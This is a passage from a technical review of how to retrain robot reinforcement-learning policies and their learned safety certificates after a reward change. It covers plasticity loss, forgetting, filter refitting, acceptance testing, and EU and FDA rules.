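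Low entropy is harmless if the policy has found the best behaviour. *Long-MDR* (2026), also about language-model agents, therefore diagnoses a collapse only when entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped rising. Training then returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues with a lower learning rate and a larger bonus for varied behaviour. Neither of these agents received a new reward, but measuring entropy and reward together would also be useful after a reward change.

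A lack of exploration and a self-sustaining false alarm leave the same gap in the records. If the filter's log shows that it blocked the new action, that points to a false alarm, and a few forced trials can confirm the cause. If the robot takes the crowded aisle on instruction, the filter allows it, and the policy soon learns to prefer that aisle, the problem was a lack of exploration. If the policy still fails to learn from good examples, its network may have lost the ability to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) notes that poor exploration and lost learning ability are easy to confuse, since an agent that learns badly also collects different data.

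### Networks that stop learning

Neural networks can become worse at learning as training goes on, a problem called loss of plasticity. In a related problem, primacy bias, a network fits its earliest data so closely that it learns poorly from later data. Either could make a robot keep its old behaviour even when the rewards are correct and it has plenty of examples of the new behaviour.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect with an extreme case. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered.

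In their second experiment, an agent that updated its networks nine times per step performed badly, but a new agent with the same design learned quickly when it received the failing agent's buffer. The data were therefore good enough, and the fault lay in the networks. After a reward change, the equivalent test is to train a fresh policy and task critic on the retrained robot's buffer, with corrected rewards. If the fresh networks learn the new behaviour and the old ones don't, the old weights are the cause.

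Nikishin and colleagues also found that periodically resetting some or all of the networks, while keeping the buffer, raised scores by roughly 25% to 35% on their benchmarks. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that the problem also arises when tasks change. As the agents cycled through a series of Atari games, they became worse at learning, fewer network units stayed active, and the learning signal weakened.

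The underlying cause is still unknown, which makes plasticity hard to measure directly, as *AltNet* (2025) points out. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by giving a network new targets, made by adding random offsets to its current outputs. If $L_{\text{before}}$ is the error on these targets and $L_{\text{after}}$ is the error after a fixed number of training steps, plasticity is

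$$P=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

A plasticity value of 1 means that the network can fit the new targets completely, and 0 means that it can't learn them at all. The measurements covered three simulated walking and running tasks with added sensor noise. Plasticity fell most sharply early in training, so a network could have lost much of it long before anyone changes the reward. Resets improved learning on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest. The worst failures occurred on one task with heavy noise, because the critic's value estimates grew out of control rather than because the network lost plasticity. This failure is easy to recognise because the estimates far exceed any total reward the agent could earn.

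McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained a simulated ant-like robot for 400 million steps, changing the ground friction every 20 million. With a standard optimiser, the robot learned well at first, but its performance eventually collapsed. Performance also sometimes collapsed with methods that fully reset little-used units. Moving each unit only part of the way back to its starting state, and moving the least useful units furthest, prevented collapse in all 15 runs. The friction tests changed only the dynamics, but a sequence of small Atari-like games changed the rewards along with everything else. The final score in the games was 52 with partial resets, 15 with the next best method and 2 with the standard optimiser.

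Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, compared old weights with random ones more directly. They trained an image classifier on data dominated by a few common classes, then continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The share of images that the classifier got right at least once in several attempts fell when training started from the old weights, but not when it started from random ones. The more unequal the original class sizes, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes. A robot whose old reward kept it on a few routes might have similar difficulty learning others, although the classifier was first trained on unbalanced data rather than an old reward.

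Several conditions affect how serious the problem is.

- **Size.** *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that primacy bias falls sharply as networks grow. Robot controllers are often small, so they may be more vulnerable than large language models.
- **Speed of change.** According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), networks can stay plastic when tasks change gradually, and much of the loss in earlier studies came from abrupt switches. A new reward is usually an abrupt switch.
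- **Exploration noise.** Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, find that the amount of random variation in a policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Low exploration and loss of plasticity may therefore occur together.
- **Learning rate.** *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links the loss to update steps that become too small as training proceeds, and finds that raising the learning rate again helps.

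A safety critic is also a neural network and can lose plasticity in the same way. It might then keep giving false alarms despite plenty of evidence that the new behaviour is safe. The certificate would then be responsible for the old behaviour, but because of its weights rather than its definition or data. If so, a fresh critic trained on the same records should not give those false alarms.

### Penalties for leaving the old policy

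Some training methods hold a policy near its predecessor on purpose. A common way is to subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the old policy's. For a single decision, with $\beta$ as the penalty's weight, the best policy under the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the old policy took the crowded aisle 1% of the time, and the new reward makes that aisle worth 10 points more than the empty one. With $\beta=10$, the best policy takes the crowded aisle only 2.7% of the time, however long training lasts. It takes that aisle 60% of the time with $\beta=2$ and 99.6% with $\beta=1$.

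Only the ratio of reward to penalty matters in this formula, which gives a convenient test. Multiplying the new reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so it weakens the pull towards the old policy. A fixed safety filter blocks the same actions at any reward scale. (Scaling the reward can affect other parts of training too, so changing $\beta$ itself is the cleaner test.)

These penalties are useful when the old behaviour is worth keeping. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three starting points on the new task: the previous policy, a policy that combines knowledge from earlier tasks, and a random one. It penalises departures from the combined policy only if that policy does best. *HuMBLE* protects the robot's learned style of movement without an explicit penalty, by using a smaller learning rate and a weaker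 bonus for varied actions. Both settings would also slow a change the engineers wanted.

### Retraining that erases safe behaviour

Retraining can also change too much. A policy uses the same weights for its task and for avoiding danger, so updates for a new task can overwrite safe behaviour. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. For example, training the image classifier of Nguyen and colleagues on rare classes helped at first, but its error on the common classes rose steadily, and overall performance eventually declined.

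Elastic weight consolidation, the weight penalty that Anisimov and colleagues compared with SafeAdapt, tries to prevent this by adding a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=\text{loss}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ measures how strongly that weight affected the old policy's choices, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula also shows why protection slows the wanted change. Take one weight whose new loss is $\tfrac{k}{2}(\theta-\theta_{\text{new}})^2$. The total is lowest at

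$$\theta=\frac{k\,\theta_{\text{new}}+\lambda F\,\theta^*}{k+\lambda F}$$

If $\lambda F$ equals $k$, the weight moves only halfway to its new best value. If $\lambda F$ is nine times $k$, the weight moves only a tenth of the way. $F$ is large for any weight that shaped the old behaviour, whether it helped the robot avoid shelves or choose the empty aisle.

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, found that weight consolidation alone did not keep simulated robots within a speed limit when their joints failed. A larger study by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, compared eight methods on three benchmarks. In two of them, a running robot lost and regained limbs every million steps, so the dynamics changed while the reward formula and the speed limit did not.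 In the third, a robot arm closed a faucet, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated the sequence, while avoiding a coffee mug. Both the reward and the objects changed with the task, but the constraint cost was always the mug's tilt.

The table shows five of the methods on the two-legged runner and the arm. PPO is a standard algorithm without safety measures. CPO limits the constraint cost of each update, and the Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty that adjusts to the violations. Safe EWC uses weight consolidation and always subtracts five times the constraint cost from the reward. Forgetting is the performance the robot has lost when it returns to a task, relative to what it had gained by learning that task.

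| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| PPO with weight consolidation | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

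Weight consolidation alone preserved some task performance on the arm but did not make either robot reliably safer. It protects whatever the old policy did, including its violations. A variant that gave less protection to weights associated with costly actions didn't solve the problem either, and its cost on the runner was 6,294.

Safe EWC had the lowest cost in the table for both robots, but it completed only 14% of the arm's tasks. The weight penalty is probably not the main reason, since PPO with the same kind of penalty succeeded 88% of the time, and the Lagrangian method, which has no weight penalty, did just as badly as Safe EWC. The penalty for tipping the mug seems to have made the arm too cautious to finish. Low success also leaves little to forget, so both methods' forgetting scores look better than they should. The study did not test the fixed cost deduction without weight consolidation,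 so we can't tell how much of Safe EWC's safety came from remembering. The arm's costs also varied enormously across tasks and the five seeds.

The most relevant result for a new reward is how the arm behaved when its task changed. With CPO, the cost spiked when the task switched from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. Unfamiliar movements could explain the first spike. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practised that task. Coursey and colleagues attribute the spikes to forgetting the constraint when the reward signal changes, although the change of objects may have contributed.

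Their clearest example of protection hindering learning is experience replay, which mixed old steps into each update. On the runner, it had the lowest forgetting of all eight methods, 0.17, but also the lowest final reward, 505. SafeAdapt's comparison suggests the same problem, since the weight penalty lowered the reward on one of two new tasks.

A frozen certificate retains what it learned about dangers, which helps when retraining makes the policy less cautious. A certificate that keeps learning could forget dangers that the new policy rarely meets, just as DreamerV2 with a small buffer forgot the second target. Ju and colleagues guard against this by keeping old failure records, though doing so may prolong false alarms.

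## Retraining practice that the evidence supports

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for handling an old certificate after a reward change. The steps below combine theorems, experiments on related problems and inference. "Proved" means proved under the theorem's assumptions, which usually include an exact certificate.

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the certificate's type and the policy behind it | Proved to matter |
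| 2. Confirm that the dynamics, the definition of failure and any target are the same | Proved to matter |
| 3. Measure which actions the filter blocks and whether they lead to failure | Simulator restarts tested for other purposes, this use inferred |
| 4. Check that the data cover what the new policy does | Harm from poor coverage tested, cut-off values inferred |
| 5. Keep, refit or rebuild | Inferred |
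| 6. Refit in rounds | Safety proved for exact barrier functions, refits tested without a reward change |
| 7. Test the result on fresh episodes | Proved, if the episodes are independent |
| 8. If old behaviour survives, compare old and retrained certificates | Inferred |

Most of these steps need a simulator, because they involve trying actions that may be dangerous.

### Identify the certificate and check what has changed

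The training code shows which policy's behaviour a certificate describes. A safety critic describes either the policy that supplies the next action or the one that produced the recorded outcomes. For a Lyapunov function that enforces a cost budget, engineers also need to know how much of the budget the old policy uses.

The second step is to check what else changed with the reward. A robot that now carries heavier loads has new dynamics, even if its motors are unchanged. For a stability certificate, it is also necessary to check whether the target has changed.

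The reward may also include part of the safety requirement. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) train a simulated pendulum on two tasks with the same dynamics and the same limit on tilt. The reward in the first task is minus the squared tilt. In the second, it is minus the squared distance from a tilt of 0.41 radians, the largest at which the pendulum can balance. Both tasks deduct 30 points and end the episode if the pendulum exceeds the limit. A policy that holds the pendulum upright for all 200 steps loses nothing on the first task but about 34 points on the second (ignoring discounting), so the same penalty is a much weaker deterrent on the second task. Luo and Ma chose 30 because a standard algorithm performed best with it, so anyone who relies on such a penalty should recheck it when the reward changes.

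### Measure what the filter blocks

To find out what the new reward favours, engineers can train a trial policy in the simulator with the filter switched off. They then record each action the policy proposes and whether the old filter would have blocked it. The trial policy will sometimes drive the robot into states from which a backup policy could not recover, so the sample should exclude those states.

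For each sampled state, they restart the simulator, force the proposed action and hand control to the backup policy. Suppose 10,000 restarts give these made-up results:

| Old filter's decision | Robot recovered | Robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 1,900 | 100 |
| Allow | 7,996 | 4 |

The filter blocked 20% of the new policy's proposed actions, and 95% of those blocks were unnecessary. It also allowed four actions that led to failure.

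A recovery shows that the action was survivable, at least in the simulator, but a failure shows only that this backup policy could not save the robot. A better one might have. If the dynamics are random, each state needs many restarts, because a single recovery could be luck. Zhang and colleagues used restarts like these to label states for their four-legged robot, but not to judge an old filter.

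The filter's own rule, set by $\alpha$, may cause some of the harmless blocks, so a high rate of them does not prove that the certificate is at fault. Engineers can check by repeating the measurement with a larger $\alpha$. If most of the harmless blocks disappear, they can keep the certificate and use the larger $\alpha$, though this leaves less margin for errors in the dynamics model.

Engineers also can't tell from the number of blocks how much reward the policy loses because of them. To estimate this loss, they can train one policy behind the old filter and another behind a slow filter that decides what to block by restarting the simulator. The second filter would be impractical on a robot, but the difference in reward between the two policies shows roughly how much the old certificate lowers performance under the new reward.

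### Check the coverage of the data

A critic can be accurate for every action in the restart test and still be unreliable elsewhere. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, gaps in the data caused this kind of error for the robot with the bag.

A simple check can show whether the certificate has to extrapolate for the trial policy. Engineers set aside some of the old records and measure the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the training data, then do the same for the trial policy's states and actions. If 99% of the old records lie within a certain distance but 30% of the new states and actions lie beyond it, the certificate has to extrapolate for that 30%.

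Another check trains several networks on the same data and looks at where they disagree. Luo and Ma do this with models $f_1,\dots,f_K$ of the dynamics:

$$\text{uncertainty}(s)=\max_{i,j}\,\big\|f_i(s,0)-f_j(s,0)\big\|$$

They set the action to zero, so they measure disagreement with no control applied. In their cart-pole task, the models at first agreed only near the states that the initial policy visited, then over a much wider region after more varied data was added. After a reward change, it would make more sense to use the new policy's action instead of zero, and to compare several safety critics as well as several dynamics models. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right than disagreement is that some are wrong, because networks with the same design can extrapolate to the same wrong value.

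Both checks should include the backup policy's actions, which FAITH's filter needed too.

### Keep, refit or rebuild

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Keep | Dynamics, failure definition and target are the same, the data cover the new policy, the filter misses no more dangers than before, and harmless blocks cost little reward |
| Refit | Dynamics, failure definition and target are the same, but the filter blocks valuable harmless actions, misses dangers or has to extrapolate |
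| Rebuild | The stored data or labels are no longer correct, a stability target has moved, or a fresh network trained on the same records makes fewer errors than the old one |

No experiment establishes the cut-off values. The operator decides what counts as "little reward" and may well accept a trip of 7 seconds where 6 would be safe. But a filter that misses more dangers under the new policy should not stay in use unchanged, however good the reward.

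Whether to refit a certificate or train a new one depends partly on whether the old weights do any harm. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) favours reuse. It starts with a learned, approximately correct value function and formally refines it using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, to adapt to changed conditions while the robot operates. Cirrincione and Fagiolini, however, recommend training the certificate from scratch after a change of reward or task.

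A warm start is harmless when the calculation that follows reaches the same answer from any starting point. Ordinary neural network training does not guarantee this. It seems safest to train both a fresh network and the old one on the same records, then keep whichever makes fewer errors on restarts not used to train either.

### Refit the certificate

The engineers first recalculate the stored rewards. They keep the recorded steps, including failures, but use simulator restarts to replace any labels that indicate only whether the old policy eventually failed.

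The next step is to train the new policy in the simulator with the old filter active and add its runs to the data. These runs make the certificate more accurate inside the old safe set, but data from outside that set have to come from runs deliberately started there.

Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Nudge*, tested this kind of repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target among bottles without tipping any by more than 15 degrees. They collected the first dataset, 9.6 million pairs of states from 1,200 runs, with a crude policy that stepped back whenever a bottle came near the limit. The barrier function trained on this data was too cautious, which they attribute to the quality of that policy. In crowded scenes, the function marked whole areas as impassable and the arm froze.

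To refine the function, they restarted the simulator from states where its value was close to zero. For up to four steps, the arm took whichever action the function rated safest. They labelled the resulting states by what happened to the bottles and trained the function further, repeating this for 47 batches. Restricting the restarts to states rated unsafe makes the function less cautious, while restricting them to states rated safe makes it more cautious. Both seem necessary after a reward change, since the old certificate may be too cautious or not cautious enough.

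The refined filter reached the target safely more often than the original one in crowded scenes. The original filter was safe but often failed to reach the target, and refitting made it much less restrictive but slightly less safe. Training used only four bottles, while the tests used up to 40, with 100 random runs at each density. One version of the refined filter had no violations with four or ten bottles. It had some with 20 and 40, but the bottles in those runs tilted by an average maximum of only 18 to 19 degrees, compared with 68 and 46 degrees without a filter.

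This is good evidence that new labels near the boundary can undo caution inherited from a data-collecting policy. But the task stayed the same, there was no hardware test, and four steps are too few to reveal a failure that develops slowly.

If the barrier function is policy-specific, the engineers then recompute it from the filtered new policy, retrain the policy with the recomputed function as the filter, and repeat. Whenever the robot is outside the current set, it should take the strongest safety action available, as in the braking example. Engineers also need to recompute a Lyapunov function for a cost budget after each policy update. The crowded-aisle example took 28 rounds of these updates.

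Engineers can reasonably stop retraining when another round no longer reduces unnecessary blocks on held-out test states. If missed dangers start to increase, engineers should return to the previous round's certificate.

### CRABS as an example of alternating training

Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS (co-trained barrier certificate for safe reinforcement learning), shows how alternating certificate and policy training works in detail. It starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost nothing, without a known model of the dynamics. Each round has four parts:

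1. The robot explores with a noisy version of its current policy. If the certificate rejects all the sampled actions, the robot takes the current policy's own action without noise.
2. The new data improve several models of the dynamics.
3. A barrier certificate $h$ is fitted to the current policy.
4. The policy trains for more reward, on condition that the certificate still holds for it.

The certificate must be non-negative at the starting state and negative at every failure state. It must also satisfy

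$$h(s)\ge 0\;\Rightarrow\;\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,\pi(s))}h(s')\ge 0$$

where $\hat T(s,\pi(s))$ contains the next states that the different models predict. The structure of the network builds in the first two conditions. For the third, the algorithm searches for states that violate it and trains on those.

The certified set can grow for two reasons. As the models improve, their predictions spread less, and the condition becomes easier to meet. The training loss also contains the term

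$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\max\{0,\;\hat h(s)-h(s)\}\big]$$

where $\hat h$ is the previous round's certificate. It penalises the new certificate wherever its value is lower than before. After a reward change this term would help to preserve the freedom that the robot already had. It would also resist a correction if the old certificate wrongly included a dangerous state, so the weight $\lambda$ might need to be lower at first.

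Luo and Ma fit the certificate around the paths of current and past policies to avoid using the network's capacity on states that earn little reward. The reward therefore shapes the certificate indirectly, through the policy. States that earned little under the old reward may be valuable under the new one, and the old certificate is likely to be least useful there. Continuing to alternate between policy and certificate training lets the certificate adapt as the policy starts visiting those states, which freezing it would prevent.

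The tests covered two pendulum tasks and two cart-pole tasks. Each task had at most four state variables, and each method was trained four times per task. CRABS had no safety violations on any task. The four comparison methods, including SQRL and Recovery RL, all had many, and even on the simple pendulum they needed at least 80 unsafe runs. A standard algorithm without safety measures earned the most reward on both cart-pole tasks. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee, because the spread of the models' predictions is only a rough measure of the models' error. They leave systems with more state variables to future work.

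In another test, Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a hand-designed one and never updated it. That version earned little reward and had many violations. They suspect that the robot sometimes could not find any action that kept it inside the set. This result may not be evidence against frozen certificates in general, because the hand-designed function may have been a poor barrier function from the start.

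The two pendulum tasks differ only in their reward. Luo and Ma trained a separate certificate for each and did not try reusing one for the other task, although doing so would have been a small, informative addition.

### A policy can come to depend on its filter

A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to be safe without it. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal among obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. They used a known formula for the barrier function, so errors in a learned certificate could not have affected the results.

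| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty for needing it | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

Without the filter, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent that had never had one. Engineers should therefore retest the policy in the simulator each time they change the filter, both with and without it. The test without the filter shows how much the robot's safety depends on the filter working.

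The penalty makes the policy safer by teaching it to avoid actions that the filter would correct. If the certificate is overcautious, the penalty would presumably teach the policy to avoid harmless actions too. Replacing the certificate would not remove that caution, because it would already be in the policy's weights. It therefore seems better to add the penalty only after the certificate has been refit.

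### Test the refitted system on fresh episodes

The final test needs episodes that played no part in training or in the choice of settings. If each episode fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

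With no failures in 3,000 episodes, the limit is just under 0.1%. Supporting the same limit takes about 4,750 episodes with one failure and about 6,300 with two.

A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high, since a fleet that completes 1,000 runs a day would average one failure a day. The result applies only to the tested combination of policy, certificate and filter settings, and to the starting conditions from which the engineers drew the episodes. Three thousand steps of one long run do not count as 3,000 episodes. A test in simulation does not measure errors in the simulator.

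Rare situations need their own test. If only 2% of episodes include a fast approach to a shelf, 3,000 episodes contain about 60 of them. Even if none of those 60 fails, the data support an upper limit of only about 5% on the failure rate for that manoeuvre. Such manoeuvres may become common under a new reward, so engineers should run extra episodes that start just before them and report those results separately.

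Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when engineers have tested several refits. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test episodes without a failure. If the engineers make ten refits that leave that rate unchanged and test each one on new episodes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To allow for ten attempts, they can require 99.5% confidence each time, which takes about 5,300 episodes without a failure.

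In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) propose using a learned certificate to find where a policy went wrong, which a failure count does not show. In each family of tasks they use, the dynamics and unsafe states stay the same while the goal, the starting point or both move by a fixed amount from one task to the next. This is fairly close to a reward change that moves a goal.

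Their certificate $C(s,i)$ depends on the state and the task number. It is negative in unsafe states and non-negative along successful demonstrations. It must fall at every step towards the goal, and its value at the start of each task must be lower than at the end of the previous one. After training it on a few tasks, they run a policy on later ones and count the steps that break these conditions.

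For a simulated car, the certificate was trained on five tasks and the policies were tested on 15 new ones. For two robot arms, there were four training tasks and six new ones. Over ten repetitions, algorithms with fewer violations also solved more of the new tasks. With obstacles present, most algorithms did badly, and some runs broke the conditions in over 90% of steps. Part of the correlation between violations and tasks solved comes from the scoring, which counts every step after a collision as a violation.

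After a reward change, engineers could look first at the steps where the certificate's conditions are violated. A violation would not necessarily mean that the robot was unsafe, because the certificate also measures progress towards the goal, and a safe detour that the new reward favours could break its conditions. The certificate also needs good demonstrations that represent the whole family of tasks. It is useful for finding problems, but acceptance still depends on the count of independent episodes.

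### Compare old and retrained certificates

If the robot still behaves as before, a comparison of four training runs can separate the certificate's influence from the old policy's. Two runs use the old certificate and two use the retrained one. Within each pair, one run continues from the old policy and its task critic, and the other starts both from random weights. All four train for the same time on the new reward, with stored rewards recalculated. Both certificates stay frozen, because an old certificate that kept learning would gradually become a new one.

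The table shows made-up rewards on a scale where the best safe policy scores 100.

| Case | Old certificate, continued policy | Old certificate, fresh policy | New certificate, continued policy | New certificate, fresh policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 62 | 95 | 96 |
| B | 60 | 95 | 61 | 96 |
| C | 60 | 78 | 77 | 96 |
| D | 60 | 61 | 62 | 96 |
| E | 60 | 61 | 60 | 62 |

In case A, replacing the certificate solves the problem, whichever policy the engineers use. In case B, the old certificate is harmless, but the old weights limit the robot's performance. In case C, both the old certificate and the old weights reduce the reward, and fixing either one recovers about half of the loss.

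In Case D, the engineers have to replace both the certificate and the policy, because either one is enough to preserve the old behaviour. This case is the easiest to misread. Replacing only the certificate gains 2 points and replacing only the policy gains 1, so neither appears to be the cause when tested alone.

In case E, neither replacement helps. The new certificate may have errors from the old one because they share data, or the policy may not explore enough. Forced trials of the new behaviour in the simulator can show which is the cause.

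How to interpret the rewards depends on the failure rates. Suppose that in case A the new certificate raises the failure rate from below 0.1% to 4%. Then at least some of the actions the old certificate blocked were probably unsafe, and the extra reward comes from taking risks. The extra reward is evidence of lock-in only if the robot stays about as safe as before.

Random variation between training runs also matters. Write $R$ for the average reward in each cell, with $o$ and $n$ for the old and new certificates and $c$ and $f$ for the continued and fresh policies. The average effect of the new certificate is

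$$\tfrac12\big[(R_{nc}-R_{oc})+(R_{nf}-R_{of})\big]$$

This average is 34.5 points in case A and 1 point in case B. If rewards within a cell have a standard deviation of 15 points, five seeds per cell give the average a standard error of 6.7 points. An effect of 35 points would be obvious, but an effect of 10 could easily be due to chance. With ten seeds per cell, the comparison takes 40 runs. At the speed Tomilin and colleagues report for their benchmark, that is about nine hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time the filter needs.

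Cirrincione and Fagiolini's seven-joint experiment tests counterparts of only the first and last of the four cells, where cases A to D look nearly the same.

### Rules on retrained components

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies to machinery sold in the European Union from 20 January 2027. It sets special assessment procedures for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned safety filter could fall into this category. Intertek (2025), which sells certification services, interprets the category to include models that stop learning before sale.

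Several of the regulation's requirements affect retraining. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Engineers should therefore refit the certificate away from the working robot and install it only after it has passed its tests. The control system must also keep a log of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, it must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. These records would include much of what engineers need to find harmless blocks.

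A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, so a reward that gives the robot a new kind of job may go beyond what the manufacturer assessed. The risk assessment has to cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale, so a manufacturer who expects to change rewards later should include those changes from the start.

An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Many reward changes would probably not meet this definition. The regulation does not cover machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

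Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the Commission must add more detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, these requirements will make the machinery regulation the main technical framework for AI with a safety function in a machine.

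US rules for medical devices make it easier to plan retraining in advance. A manufacturer generally needs a new submission when a software change could significantly affect safety and effectiveness, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative, in which the manufacturer's original submission includes a plan that lists the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the changes described in it do not each need a new submission. For a medical robot with a learned filter, the plan could specify, before anyone sees the results, the refit procedure, the number of test episodes and the highest acceptable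 failure rate.

The July 2026 amendments require future European aviation rules on AI safety components to take the EU AI Act's requirements into account, but do not set out a procedure for retraining such a component.
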